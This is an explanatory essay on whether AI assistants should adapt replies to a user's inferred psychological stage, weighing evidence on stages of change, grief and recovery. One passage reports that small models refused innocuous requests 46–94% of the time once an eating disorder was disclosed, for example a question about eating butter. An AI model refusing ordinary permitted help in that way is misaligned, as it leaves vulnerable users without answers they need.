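# Should conversational AI adapt its behavior to an inferred psychological stage of the user?

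## What it means for an assistant to adapt to a user's psychological stage

People often write to conversational assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT about their health, money or troubles. Their messages contain signs of how they are doing, and an assistant can change its answer in response. People disagree about whether it should, especially when it is responding to a psychological stage. A psychological stage is one position in a sequence that people supposedly pass through, like the stages of quitting smoking or recovering from trauma. Adaptation means a change in tone, content or challenge level based on what the system infers about the user. Challenge level is how much the assistant disagrees, raises hard subjects or asks the user to do difficult things.

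Advice on balanced diets and workout routines is a reasonable answer for most people who ask about losing weight, but it could harm a user who has shown a history of disordered eating. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave this example in 2026 when it announced $5 million in grants for research on AI and users' wellbeing.

Suppose a user named Ruth mentions that in college she went days barely eating, and that her sister still watches what she eats. Twenty minutes later, she asks for a plan to lose fifteen pounds by June. An assistant that ignores the earlier message gives her a calorie target, a weekly weigh-in and some encouragement.

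Content is the easiest thing to change. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, for example, the assistant can talk about regular meals without giving numbers. Anthropic requires this in its apps through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), by April Claude was supposed to leave exact figures and detailed diet or exercise plans out of the rest of a conversation once these signs appeared, even when the aim was to steer the user toward something healthier.

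Tone is harder to get right. The assistant could stop cheering on weight loss and be gentler, but gentleness can turn into agreement, and a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls engagement and validation "dangerous accelerants for eating disorders." The assistant also has to decide how much to challenge Ruth. It could say outright that her earlier message is a reason for caution, ask what is behind the June deadline, and suggest that she see a doctor before she changes what she eats. Or it could leave her history alone and talk about breakfast. These replies would feel very different to Ruth, even though neither contains a number.

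Some evidence suggests that the same reply carries different risks for different people. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models of the time and had another model rate their safety on a seven-point scale. The rater saw each answer once with no information about the user and once with a user profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, "safe". With the profiles of highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, "somewhat unsafe". The size of that drop is uncertain, because nobody validated the ratings against human experts at any significant scale, and a rater that has just read about a user's misfortunes may give almost any answer a lower score. The second experiment is a greater challenge to the case for adaptation. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about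 the user to the question itself, and the gap did not fully close, so giving a model information about a user's situation does not ensure that it responds well.

The best-known failure in this area is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, promoted in 2023 while it was closing its human helpline. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder." Tessa gave her a weekly weight-loss rate, a calorie ceiling and a daily calorie deficit, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

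The researchers who built Tessa gave it only prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for these users. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added a feature that generated new replies. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the association, but Cass's founder said the change was part of NEDA's contract.

Tessa shows that a system that disregards a user's condition can give dangerous advice, but it is much weaker evidence that assistants should infer conditions. Tessa didn't need to infer anything, because the service was for people at risk of eating disorders and Maxwell had said she had one. A flat ban on diet tips would have been enough. The case for inference is stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because most people who ask it for a weight-loss plan have no history of eating disorders and would lose a useful answer under the same ban.

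### State, stage, trait and diagnosis

Several different facts about Ruth could matter to the reply, and it is easy to run them together.

On Tuesday night she tries on a dress, panics and opens the app. The panic is a psychological state, meaning how she feels or thinks at the moment, and it may be gone in ten minutes. A state can also be hard to detect when the user's wording is neutral. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they have been taking a new medication for two weeks. The user might be anxious about side effects, pleased with progress or thinking of stopping, and each state calls for a different answer. The paper's system, PUMA, revises its estimate of the user's state at every turn and keeps that estimate separate from its memory of facts and preferences.

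Ruth has also been a perfectionist since she was a girl. This is a trait, a disposition that will remain after the panic has passed.

If Ruth has spent the past six weeks trying to eat regular meals, a therapist might place her in an early stage of recovery. A stage lasts longer than a state, usually weeks or months. Unlike the other terms, "stage" also implies that Ruth has a position in a sequence and that something comes next. The stage is stated if she tells the assistant where she is, and inferred if the system works it out from her messages.

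A diagnosis is a clinician's finding that a person meets published criteria for a disorder. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, stress the difference between eating disorders, which have diagnostic thresholds in the American psychiatric manual, and disordered eating, which covers restriction, purging and similar behavior that may fall short of those thresholds. Ruth's remark about college is a sign of disordered eating, but it does not establish that she ever had anorexia, and it reveals very little about how she is eating now.

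### The five stages of change

The sequence that designers of health software most often borrow is the transtheoretical model, which the psychologists James Prochaska and Carlo DiClemente developed from work on smoking. The *Systematic review of frameworks used to conceptualise health pathways* gives the time limits that separate its stages:

- **Precontemplation:** the smoker is not thinking about stopping.
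- **Contemplation:** the smoker plans to stop within six months, though not in the next 30 days.
- **Preparation:** the smoker plans to stop within 30 days.
- **Action:** the smoker stopped less than six months ago.
- **Maintenance:** the smoker stopped more than six months ago.

Some people in the first stage know that they ought to change but have lost heart after several failed attempts, as *Evaluating the gut microbiome, dietary patterns, and cognition* notes, so a person in this stage is not necessarily in denial. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* states the model's recommendation that people should get help suited to the stage they are in. Researchers call this a stage-matched intervention.

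A person is in a stage only with respect to a particular behavior, and someone has to choose that behavior. As a dieter, Ruth is in preparation. She has a goal and a date, so the obvious matched help is a concrete plan. But as someone recovering from food restriction, she may be in maintenance and at risk of slipping, and then she should not get a concrete plan. The assistant cannot tell from the model which description it should use.

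### Four ways adaptation comes about

A model may respond to cues about a user without being instructed to. Pucci and colleagues measured this in three small, downloadable models from 2024, using 11,712 prompts, each with a line of context and a request. When both were innocuous, Google's Gemma refused outright 5% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama never did. When the context disclosed an eating disorder but the request was still innocuous, Gemma refused 94% of the time and the other two about 46%.

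So some adaptation happens by default, but it is crude, and how much occurs depends heavily on the model. In one of the sample prompts, a person with anorexia asks whether they can eat butter, and a refusal is an odd response to someone who may badly need to hear yes. A clinician on the team judged every full refusal in a sample of the replies to be safe, although the clinicians the team consulted also cautioned that there is more to consider than refusal. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to count both harmful compliance and overrefusal as failures. These prompts also named the disorder, whereas Ruth only hinted at hers.

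A company can also tell the model to look for signs of a user's psychological state, as Anthropic does with its rule on disordered eating. Such instructions can help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in general. But Anthropic's system prompts apply only to its own apps, not to the programming interface that other firms use to build on Claude, so a dieting app that runs on the same model has no such rule unless its developer writes one.

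The instructions can also limit what Claude says about the inferences it acts on. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) keeps the ban on numbers and forbids Claude to name a diagnosis the person has not disclosed or to offer a theory of why someone restricts food. Claude should therefore act on what it notices about Ruth and suggest a professional without giving her a clinical label. There are good reasons for this restraint, but it means she may get a different answer and have only a vague idea why.

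The third method uses a classifier, a separate model that sorts messages or conversations into categories. When the classifier flags something, the company can add an instruction to the conversation or send the conversation to another model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes both responses: Claude may receive reminders, and some queries to the more capable Claude Fable 5 go to Opus 5 instead. This rerouting is for subjects like cybersecurity, and Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes catches harmless requests. The same methods work for psychological signals, and OpenAI has used routing in ChatGPT for signs of acute distress.

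Finally, an assistant can adapt to a user based on a note stored from earlier chats. Without one, caution lasts only as long as the conversation. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat with Claude could open a new chat and get detailed information about harmful substances. A note can also make caution last too long. If Ruth recovers but the note stays, the assistant might still decline to tell her how much protein is in an egg two years later. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), since August Claude's memory has left out topics such as health unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics.

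### The argument in six premises

The case for adapting to an inferred stage rests on six claims.

1. People are in distinct psychological stages.
2. Help that matches a person's stage works better than help that does not.
3. The system can infer the stage from what the user writes.
4. The gains from matching outweigh the cost of the errors.
5. The user agrees to this, or would agree if asked.
6. The system acts for the user's ends.

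These are separate claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next. Ruth could really be in a stage of recovery and still benefit no more from help matched to that stage than from sound help given to everyone, which is why researchers have run trials of stage matching. Matching could work in a clinic, where a counselor asks questions, but fail in a chat where the system has only two paragraphs about a dress to go on. Even an accurate system can do more harm than good if its rare mistakes are bad enough. And Ruth might benefit from matched help but still be angry to learn that software had been assessing her recovery.

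The sixth premise is the easiest to overlook because well-meaning designers take it for granted, but PUMA shows why it needs to be stated. Luo and colleagues designed PUMA to score each possible reply by how much uncertainty about the user would remain afterwards and how well the user's predicted response fits the system's preferred outcomes. They tested it on health counseling, where the user presumably shares the preferred outcome, but the scoring doesn't require this. A company could set the preference to a longer session or a renewed subscription, and the same knowledge of Ruth's state would serve that goal equally well.

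The argument needs all six. If there are no stages, the system has nothing to match, and if it cannot detect them, it matches its help to its own mistakes. Without the user's agreement, the practice becomes paternalism, which is acting for someone's good without their consent. If the practice serves somebody else's ends, it should not be called help.

A failed premise would not rule out every kind of adaptation, though. Anthropic's rule on disordered eating doesn't use stages. It calls for withholding numbers when a user shows signs of the condition, wherever the person may be in recovery. The rule could therefore be justified even if the first two premises were false, though it would still raise questions about detection, error, consent and purpose. The same is true of adapting to a user in immediate danger, because the system has to recognize the danger but doesn't need to know what stage,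 if any, the person is in.

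## Whether psychological stages exist

Psychologists have proposed stages of quitting smoking, grieving, recovering from trauma and living with schizophrenia. The first premise is true only if some of these sequences describe how people actually change. A list of stages is little evidence of this by itself, since anyone can divide smokers into five named groups.

### Stages and cut points

Weinstein, Rothman and Sutton (1998), in *Stage Theories of Health Behavior*, thought that researchers were confused about what a stage theory is and how to test one. They set out four requirements:

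1. The theory defines a set of categories.
2. The categories have an order.
3. People in the same category face similar barriers to moving on.
4. People in different categories face different barriers.

*The Precaution Adoption Process Model* (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008) allows some flexibility in the first two requirements: categories can have blurry edges, and people can slide backward. Some people move through stages so fast that they effectively skip them, like a patient who agrees to a new screening test as soon as the doctor recommends it. The requirements about barriers are harder to meet, and an assistant depends on them. If everyone faces the same barriers, the same help suits everyone and knowing a user's stage is useless. If people in one stage face unrelated barriers, knowing the stage doesn't show the assistant how to help.

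A stage also has to be more than a cut point on a continuous scale. Doctors often use 38°C as a convenient cutoff for fever, but nothing starts happening in the body at 38.0 that wasn't happening at 37.9. A pupa, by contrast, differs from a caterpillar in kind. Stephen Sutton, a Cambridge psychologist who co-wrote the 1998 criteria, uses Albert Bandura's word "pseudostages" for slices of a continuous scale that researchers present as stages (Sutton, in *Stages*).

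Bandura's standard is stricter. *A review of health behaviour theories* summarizes it as requiring that true stages differ in kind, come in a fixed sequence and never reverse. Any theory of quitting that allows for relapse fails this standard, so the looser criteria are fairer.

### Two smokers and a calendar

The transtheoretical model is meant to describe real stages. The Cochrane review *Stage-based interventions for smoking cessation* (2010) describes the model's stages as a "discrete series" that smokers move through before they quit successfully.

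Sutton reproduces the questions that the model's developers at the University of Rhode Island use to sort smokers into stages. The questions use the familiar limits of 30 days and six months, but to count as being in preparation, a smoker who plans to quit within 30 days must also have quit for at least 24 hours in the past year. Otherwise she is classified as being in contemplation.

Suppose two smokers, Dan and Marta, answer these questions on June 1. Both smoke a pack a day, and both quit for a weekend last winter. Dan plans to quit on July 1, which is 30 days away, so he is in preparation. Marta plans to quit on July 2, so she is in contemplation. The University of Rhode Island's *Detailed Overview* describes people in contemplation as not ready for traditional action-oriented programs, and people in preparation as the ones to recruit for them. An assistant that followed this advice would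 help Dan plan his first week without cigarettes and invite Marta to weigh the pros and cons of quitting. On June 2, Marta's quit date would be 30 days away, so she would qualify for a plan too, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

Every sorting rule has awkward cases near the line, and this one would be harmless if most smokers on one side clearly differed from those on the other. The 24-hour rule causes a more serious problem because, as Sutton notes, it means no smoker can ever be "prepared" for a first attempt to quit. If Marta had never tried to quit, she could not reach preparation, however firm her plans were.

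Small changes in wording can also leave people without a stage. Li, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *An evaluation study of a gender-specific smoking cessation program*, counseled 457 women in Hong Kong according to their stage. Under the rules as the paper states them, a smoker is in contemplation only if she has made no 24-hour quit attempt in the past year and doesn't plan to quit within 30 days. A woman who plans to quit next week for the first time therefore fits neither contemplation nor preparation. About 29% of the women had never tried to quit, so this gap could easily have affected some of them, though a counselor can work around it in conversation.

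The labels also don't match what smokers are thinking. In *Are Most Precontemplators Contemplating Smoking Cessation?*, Herzog and Blagg (2007) sent 242 smokers the standard questions and others about their motivation. More than half of the "precontemplators" were contemplating quitting, and most of the "contemplators" were already trying to. They concluded that the stages do not appear to be distinct categories.

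Other ways of measuring the stages do no better. Sutton describes a questionnaire, the URICA, that scores each person separately on four stages. If the stages were distinct, people who scored high on one should score low on the others. But scores for neighboring stages rise and fall together, and so do those for contemplation and maintenance, which are not neighbors. The questions used to sort people into stages also vary in reliability. When researchers asked the same people twice within a short period, agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

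People in the same stage of the model don't always face the same barriers, either. Precontemplation includes both smokers who are discouraged about quitting and smokers who know little about the harm of smoking. Information might help the uninformed smokers, but the discouraged ones have probably already heard it and need a reason to think their next attempt will go differently.

The best evidence for the model concerns the fourth requirement. The *Detailed Overview* reports that smokers in the early stages mostly use mental strategies, such as recalling what they have heard about how to stop, while smokers in later stages rely more on practical ones, such as removing reminders of cigarettes from the house. Real stages would produce roughly this pattern, but it only shows what people tend to do at each point. Practical strategies might help people in the early stages just as much if somebody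 suggested them. Other measures in the same overview look like a continuous scale, with confidence rising steadily from the first stage to the last and temptation falling. The proper test is an experiment that gives some people help meant for a different stage, but most of the supporting studies Sutton reviewed only compared different people at one moment.

### West's attack and the replies

In 2005 the British psychologist Robert West called on researchers to abandon the model. He argued that its dividing lines between stages were arbitrary and that it wrongly assumed people have stable, coherent plans. The *Systematic review of frameworks used to conceptualise health pathways* lists both among the standing criticisms, along with a third, that the model ignores reward and punishment. West also worried that clinicians would hold back effective treatment from smokers they judged unready.

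A year later, West and his colleague Taj Sohal published a national survey, *"Catastrophic" pathways to smoking cessation*, which found that unplanned attempts to quit succeeded more often than planned ones. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because people may forget unplanned attempts that failed quickly. The finding also doesn't refute the stages under the looser criteria, which let people pass through them very quickly. But if many successful quitters stop smoking within hours of having no plan to quit, an assistant that waits for them to reach the preparation stage will often be too late.

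Carlo DiClemente, who developed the model with James Prochaska, called West's article a premature obituary. Prochaska responded with *Moving beyond the transtheoretical model* (2006) and later answered another critic, Thaddeus Herzog, in *Herzog's (2008) criteria for evaluating TTM* (2010). The Rhode Island group has long defended the model by arguing that change is a process and that programs designed for people ready to act leave out most smokers. In the American samples the group cites, about 40% of smokers were in precontemplation and only 20% in preparation, while in several European samples about 70% were in precontemplation. This is a good argument for offering something to people who aren't ready, but it would be just as good if readiness were a continuous scale.

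*Measuring Stages of Change* (2013) accepts the criticisms of the sorting questions but argues that readiness is still better understood as stages than as a continuum, and it recommends a revised version of the model. A therapist may be able to use the general idea of stages and ignore the sorting questions. Software can't do that as easily because it needs a rule for deciding which stage each user is in.

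In 2022, Sussman, Ayala and colleagues tried to explain, in *Reflections on the Continued Popularity of the Transtheoretical Model*, why the model was still popular even though many researchers had discredited it. Designers still use it. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* includes the model's stages in its framework, although it mentions the objection that they may be arbitrary.

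None of this proves that habit change has no stages. Weinstein and Sandman's precaution adoption process model defines its stages by what a person has thought or decided, with no time limits before action. A person may never have thought about testing her house for radon, may be undecided, or may have decided for or against it. These states plausibly differ in kind. Weinstein and colleagues cite research showing that people who have made up their minds respond differently to new information and are harder to persuade. In a 1986 survey of a high-risk region, half the respondents had never considered testing their homes, though all of them said they knew what radon was. The transtheoretical model would put them in the same stage as people who had thought carefully about testing and refused. Still, Weinstein and colleagues call their model a skeleton that researchers have to fill in for each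 behavior, and Sutton counted only a handful of studies that had used it.

### Grief

The five stages of grief are better known than the stages of change but have less evidence behind them. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance in *On Death and Dying* (1969). Avis, Stroebe and Schut note in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* (2021) that she had interviewed terminally ill patients but extended the stages to their families in the same book. Decades later she and David Kessler wrote that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief" and that not everyone goes through all of them. A theory with no particular order fails the second requirement, so this later account doesn't describe stages in the sense that premise 1 needs.

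In the most prominent test, *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief* (2007), Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues followed 233 bereaved people in Connecticut for up to two years after the death. Interviewers rated their disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance, with yearning replacing Kübler-Ross's bargaining. Acceptance was the most common response throughout, and yearning was the strongest negative feeling, whereas the theory predicts that disbelief dominates at first and acceptance comes last.

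The same study is also the best evidence for the stages. When the researchers rescaled the five measures, the peaks appeared in the predicted order. Disbelief was highest at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance kept rising. Rescaling makes it easier to see when each feeling peaks, but it hides their relative strength, so a small rise in anger can look as important as months of yearning.

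These curves are also averages, and an average can show a sequence that nobody went through. Suppose half of a group of widows feel angry in the fifth month but never depressed, and the other half feel depressed in the sixth month but never angry. The group's anger will peak before its depression, but no widow has moved from one to the other. The interview schedule also made individual sequences hard to see. According to Pallimed's *Good Grief* (2007), a commentary on a palliative care blog, the researchers interviewed people one to six months, six to twelve months, and twelve to twenty-four months after the death. All four negative feelings peaked within the first period, so a single interview with someone in those months could not have shown the order of that person's feelings.

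Holland and Neimeyer (2010), in *An examination of stage theory of grief*, tested whether grief follows stages in 614 bereaved young adults and found only limited support. Distress rose again as the second anniversary of the death approached, and whether people had made sense of the loss predicted their grief much better than the time since the death did.

People may also differ in the course their grief takes, which a single sequence can't capture. *Trajectories of prolonged grief one to six years after a natural disaster* sorted bereaved people into resilient, recovering and chronic groups. The resilient group had more acceptance and less yearning, anger and disbelief than the others at every measurement. It is simpler to suppose that they grieved differently than that they went through all five stages before the first measurement.

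Differences between people can easily be mistaken for stages. *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care among informal caregivers*, a study of Croatians looking after a dying spouse, found some caregivers in denial, some depressed and some slowly coming to accept the loss. It describes this as possibly consistent with Kübler-Ross's stages. But it would be just as consistent with three kinds of people who never move from one group to another. An assistant that sees one message from each of three grieving users likewise can't tell whether they are at different stages or just grieve differently.

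In 2017 the bereavement researchers Margaret Stroebe, Henk Schut and Kathrin Boerner urged everyone, including bereaved people, to discard the stage theory of grief. Their article, *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals*, objects that professionals treat the stages as a path people must follow to adapt to a loss. One family doctor interviewed for *General Practitioners' experiences of bereavement care and their educational support needs* described explaining the stages to bereaved patients. The National Cancer Institute's *Grief, Bereavement, and Coping With Loss* tells American health professionals that there is no preestablished linear process for resolving grief.

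There is less evidence that the stages cause harm than that they are wrong. Avis and colleagues warn that people may feel they are grieving incorrectly. This is plausible, but their study counted websites and did not follow mourners. Of 72 sites about grief, 44 presented the five stages, and 26 of those warned that grief isn't linear. Language models are trained on text like this, so they have probably absorbed both the stages and the warnings. A widow might tell an assistant, two months after her husband's funeral, that she misses him but has accepted his death. Her reaction would be quite ordinary by the Connecticut results, but an assistant that applied the stages might classify her as being in denial and start preparing her for anger.

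### Recovery from trauma and mental illness

The American psychiatrist Judith Herman divided recovery from trauma into three phases in *Trauma and Recovery* (1992). Survivors first establish safety, then remember and mourn what happened, and then reconnect with ordinary life. The order is practical. For example, a woman whose violent husband still has a key to the house needs a new lock before she needs to go over her memories.

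This makes Herman's theory mainly advice about what a therapist should do first. It doesn't predict that survivors will move through the phases by themselves, and Herman called her stages "a convenient fiction, not to be taken too literally." The advice could be sound even if no survivor's life divided neatly into three phases. Trials of phased therapy can test whether patients need a separate safety phase before they work on memories.

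Retta Andresen, Lindsay Oades and Peter Caputi used people's accounts of living with schizophrenia to develop a theory of recovery with five stages: moratorium (withdrawal and hopelessness), awareness, preparation, rebuilding and growth. In 2006 they published a questionnaire, the Stages of Recovery Instrument, that scores a person on each stage and assigns them to the stage with the highest score. The items fell into three clusters instead of five, and neighboring stages overlapped. Sutton found the same problem with the stages of change. The scores may still be a useful measure of how far along a person feels.

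### Relapse, and more than one problem

The Rhode Island group that developed the transtheoretical model expects relapse after most attempts to change a health behavior, and it reports that only about 15% of people who relapse on smoking or exercise return all the way to precontemplation. The model's sorting rule requires a 24-hour quit attempt for preparation. A smoker who quit in the spring and started again in the summer has already made that attempt, so she can go straight back into preparation, while a first-timer with the same plan can't. An assistant that treated her as a beginner would be wrong even by the model's own rules.

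The other theories treat setbacks differently. Herman expected survivors to return to earlier problems repeatedly, and new danger would be a reason to work on safety first. Andresen's team defined recovery by hope, identity, meaning and responsibility, so a person's symptoms can come back without lowering their stage. Kübler-Ross's sequence has no rule for a widow who was fine in October and can't get out of bed on her wedding anniversary. Someone who says "I'm back where I started" could therefore have changed stage according to one theory but not another.

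Stages are harder to apply to people with several problems. A man can be six weeks off cocaine, have no intention of drinking less, and be grieving for his brother. The stages of change can describe the first two, as long as the assistant keeps a separate stage for each behavior. The URICA questionnaire can't, because its items refer to "the problem" without naming one. Describing his grief requires another theory. The same label can also mean different things in different theories. "Preparation" means setting a quit date in one and getting ready to rebuild a life in another. A single "recovery stage" field in his profile would therefore be meaningless.

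### A weaker first premise

Premise 1 can still hold in a weaker form, which is that people differ in how ready they are to change a particular behavior and in how distressed they are, and that both can change over time. Even the critics' evidence supports this, since Herzog and Blagg could show that the stages underestimated smokers' motivation only because motivation varies and other questions can measure it. One simple measure is a readiness ruler, a line from 0 to 10 on which people mark how ready they are to change. In one study that Sutton describes, a ruler for drinking correlated at 0.77 with a much longer questionnaire, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

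A few sharp distinctions also remain valid because it matters whether certain events have happened, such as whether Marta has set a quit date or smoked today. Sutton recommends defining stages by events like these and dropping the arbitrary time limits. Users can also state such facts more easily, and an assistant can use them without assuming that stages follow any sequence.

But the weaker premise gives an assistant much less information about the user. If Marta were in a true stage, the assistant could predict her likely barriers and have some idea of what comes next. A readiness score of 8 suggests that she is close to quitting but doesn't identify what is in her way. More than a third of the women in Li and colleagues' study lived with another smoker, and the counselors had to be ready to discuss weight gain with those who feared it. Living with a smoker or fear of weight gain could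 be Marta's real problem, whatever her readiness score.

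## Whether matching help to a stage improves outcomes

Suppose a clinic mails 500 smokers a booklet written for their stage of change and mails nothing to another 500. Six months later, more people in the first group have quit. The clinic has learned that its booklet helps, but a booklet that ignored stages might have worked just as well. To test whether the staging mattered, the clinic would have to send the second group a booklet of the same length and quality, written for smokers in general.

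In a third design, some people receive help meant for the wrong stage. This helps test the theory by showing whether matched help works better than mismatched help. But premise 2 depends mostly on how staged help compares with sound general help, which is what an assistant would give if it didn't infer stages. Few researchers have made that comparison.

### The smoking trials

Most of the evidence comes from studies of quitting smoking. Cahill, Lancaster and Green reviewed 41 randomized trials with more than 33,000 participants in the Cochrane review *Stage-based interventions for smoking cessation*. For their main outcome, they counted smokers as having quit only if they had stayed off cigarettes for at least six months, and they used results confirmed by a chemical test where possible.

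The results are relative risks. A relative risk is the share of people who quit in one group divided by the share who quit in the other, so 1 means no difference and 1.32 means the share was 32% higher in the first group. The interval after each figure is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the trials have not shown a difference. The last column converts the relative risks into numbers of people, assuming that 100 of every 1,000 smokers in the comparison group would quit.

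| Comparison | Trials | Relative risk (95% interval) | Quitters per 1,000 with staged help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged and standard versions of the same self-help materials | 2 | 0.93 (0.62 to 1.39) | 93 (62 to 139) |
| Staged and standard versions of the same counseling | 2 | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) | 100 (82 to 122) |
| Staged self-help systems and any standard self-help | 6 | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.59) | 127 (101 to 159) |
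| Staged self-help and usual care or assessment only | 12 | 1.32 (1.17 to 1.48) | 132 (117 to 148) |
| Staged individual counseling and any control | 13 | 1.24 (1.08 to 1.42) | 124 (108 to 142) |

The last two rows show that helping smokers works. Only the first two isolate the effect of matching that help to a stage, and they show no sign of a benefit. Those two rows cover four trials with 3,255 patients, according to Corey Fogleman's summary of *Stage-based interventions for smoking cessation* in *American Family Physician*.

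There are only four trials, and the confidence intervals are wide. The self-help data are consistent with staging producing anywhere from 38 fewer quitters per 1,000 to 39 more. Even ten more quitters per 1,000 would matter in a product with millions of users, and these trials could easily have missed a gain that small. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Are stage-based interventions more effective than non-stage-based ones*, calls the extra value of staging "currently unclear," which seems about right.

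The third row is the best result for staging in the review, and its interval only just excludes 1. But those six trials did not isolate the effect of staging. The staged systems could also have differed from the standard self-help in length or personal detail, and either difference might explain why more people quit.

In *The effect of Transtheoretical Model based interventions on smoking cessation*, Aveyard, Massey and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 2,471 British smokers to a staged self-help program or to ordinary self-help and followed them for a year. The staged program did not prove more effective than ordinary self-help. The transtheoretical model also predicts that staging should help most in precontemplation and contemplation, since ordinary materials supposedly suit only smokers who are ready to act. They found no evidence of that either, and when they analyzed the ordinary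 materials, they found advice suitable for every stage. They concluded that staged programs may have done modestly better in other trials because those programs were more intensive.

Their content analysis also weakens the trial as a test of the theory, because the control group's advice was never really mismatched to their stages. But the finding is encouraging for people designing assistants, since it shows that ordinary written advice can contain something for smokers in every stage, even when nobody knows a reader's stage.

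In an earlier review, *Systematic review of the effectiveness of stage based interventions*, Riemsma, Pattenden and colleagues (2003) found 23 trials, 11 of which compared staged help with unstaged help. One of the 11 clearly favored staging, two gave mixed results and eight found no significant difference. Riemsma and colleagues concluded that staged help was no better than unstaged help or no help at all. They were probably too pessimistic about the comparison with no help, because they counted significant results, and small trials can miss real effects. When Cahill, Lancaster and Green pooled their trials, staged help did beat usual care.

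Few of the trials in the 2003 review reported checking the questionnaire that sorted people into stages, so some smokers may have received help meant for the wrong stage. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it doesn't strengthen the case for adapting an assistant to a user's stage, because an assistant with no questionnaire could also get the stage wrong.

A more recent overview, *Effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions among adults* (Hersi, Beck and colleagues, 2024), drew on 22 Cochrane reviews and listed both stage-based counseling and untailored printed self-help materials among the methods that help people quit. It included only comparisons with inactive, minimal or usual care, so it couldn't show whether matching counseling to a stage adds any benefit.

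### Deliberate mismatches

Supporters of stage matching have better evidence from experiments that deliberately give some people help meant for a different stage. In *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, Weinstein and colleagues (1998) used such an experiment to test their own precaution adoption process model. They ran it in Columbus, Ohio, where most homes had high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer.

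The 1,897 homeowners in the analysis watched a six-minute introduction to radon and then said whether they were undecided about testing their homes or had decided to test. The researchers randomly assigned them to a five-minute video about the risk in local homes, a five-minute video about how to test (with an order form), both videos, or nothing further. They expected the risk video to suit undecided people and the how-to video to suit people who had decided. Nine or ten weeks later, interviewers phoned the homeowners to ask whether they had ordered a test.

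| | No second video | Risk video | How-to video | Both videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided people who moved at least one stage | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided people who ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Decided people who ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

Among people who had decided to test, the how-to video quadrupled orders, while the risk video made no significant difference. This is a large effect on actual behavior. The results are also hard to explain with a single scale of readiness, because the risk video did help undecided people make up their minds.

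The results in the middle row fit stage matching less well. Undecided people who saw the risk video, which was supposed to match their stage, ordered fewer tests than those who saw the how-to video. The risk video persuaded many of them that they should test, but hardly any did. Weinstein and colleagues suggest that the how-to video won over some reluctant people by making the test look so cheap and easy that they might as well do it.

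By a rough estimate from these figures, homeowners would order the most tests if everyone got both videos, which doesn't require knowing anyone's stage. A group of 1,000 homeowners with the same mix of stages as the sample, about 29% undecided and 71% decided, would order about 240 tests if each person got the matching video, about 260 if everyone got the how-to video, and about 310 if everyone got both.

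A defender of stages could fairly reply that matching is meant to happen in sequence. Undecided people would get the how-to video after the risk video had changed their minds, but the experiment ended before that second step. Weinstein and colleagues also defend matching on practical grounds: the combined video was twice as long, and its risk half was unnecessary for people who had already decided. Length matters less in a chat than in a broadcast campaign, because one short reply can include both a sentence about the risk and a sentence about where to buy a kit.

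Radon testing is also an easy case because it takes one purchase (the short-term kit cost $7) and doesn't require breaking a habit. The researchers wrote that they had not proved that people pass through distinct stages, or that giving the treatments in the recommended order works better than another order.

Dijkstra, Conijn and De Vries (2006), in *A match-mismatch test of a stage model of behaviour change*, tried the same approach with 481 smokers and ex-smokers, using a different stage model. Each participant got one of three letters. One promoted the benefits of quitting, another eased worries about its drawbacks, and the third tried to build self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can quit. Two months later, 44.7% of the people whose letter matched their stage had moved to a later stage, compared with 25.8% of those whose letter didn't match. Software tailored all three letters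 to the reader, so personal attention alone can't explain the difference.

That is a substantial difference, but the main outcome was movement between stages, so a smoker who started to consider quitting counted as a success, as did one who stopped smoking. Any doubt about the boundaries between stages therefore applies to this outcome too, and the undecided homeowners in Columbus show how much movement between stages can differ from changes in behavior. Nobody in the Dutch experiment got a letter that covered all three subjects, so the experiment also can't show whether matched letters work better than a good general one.

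### Tailored messages

A message can be adapted to a person's stage or to other facts about them. Researchers call this wider practice tailoring, and it has a better record of improving outcomes than stage matching does.

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar et al., 2007) pooled 57 studies of printed health materials, with 58,454 participants, and found a correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and changes in health behavior, where 0 would be no relationship. If half of all participants had changed their behavior, this correlation would mean that about 54% of people with tailored materials changed, compared with 46% of the others. The effect is small for any one reader but could add up across a large population.

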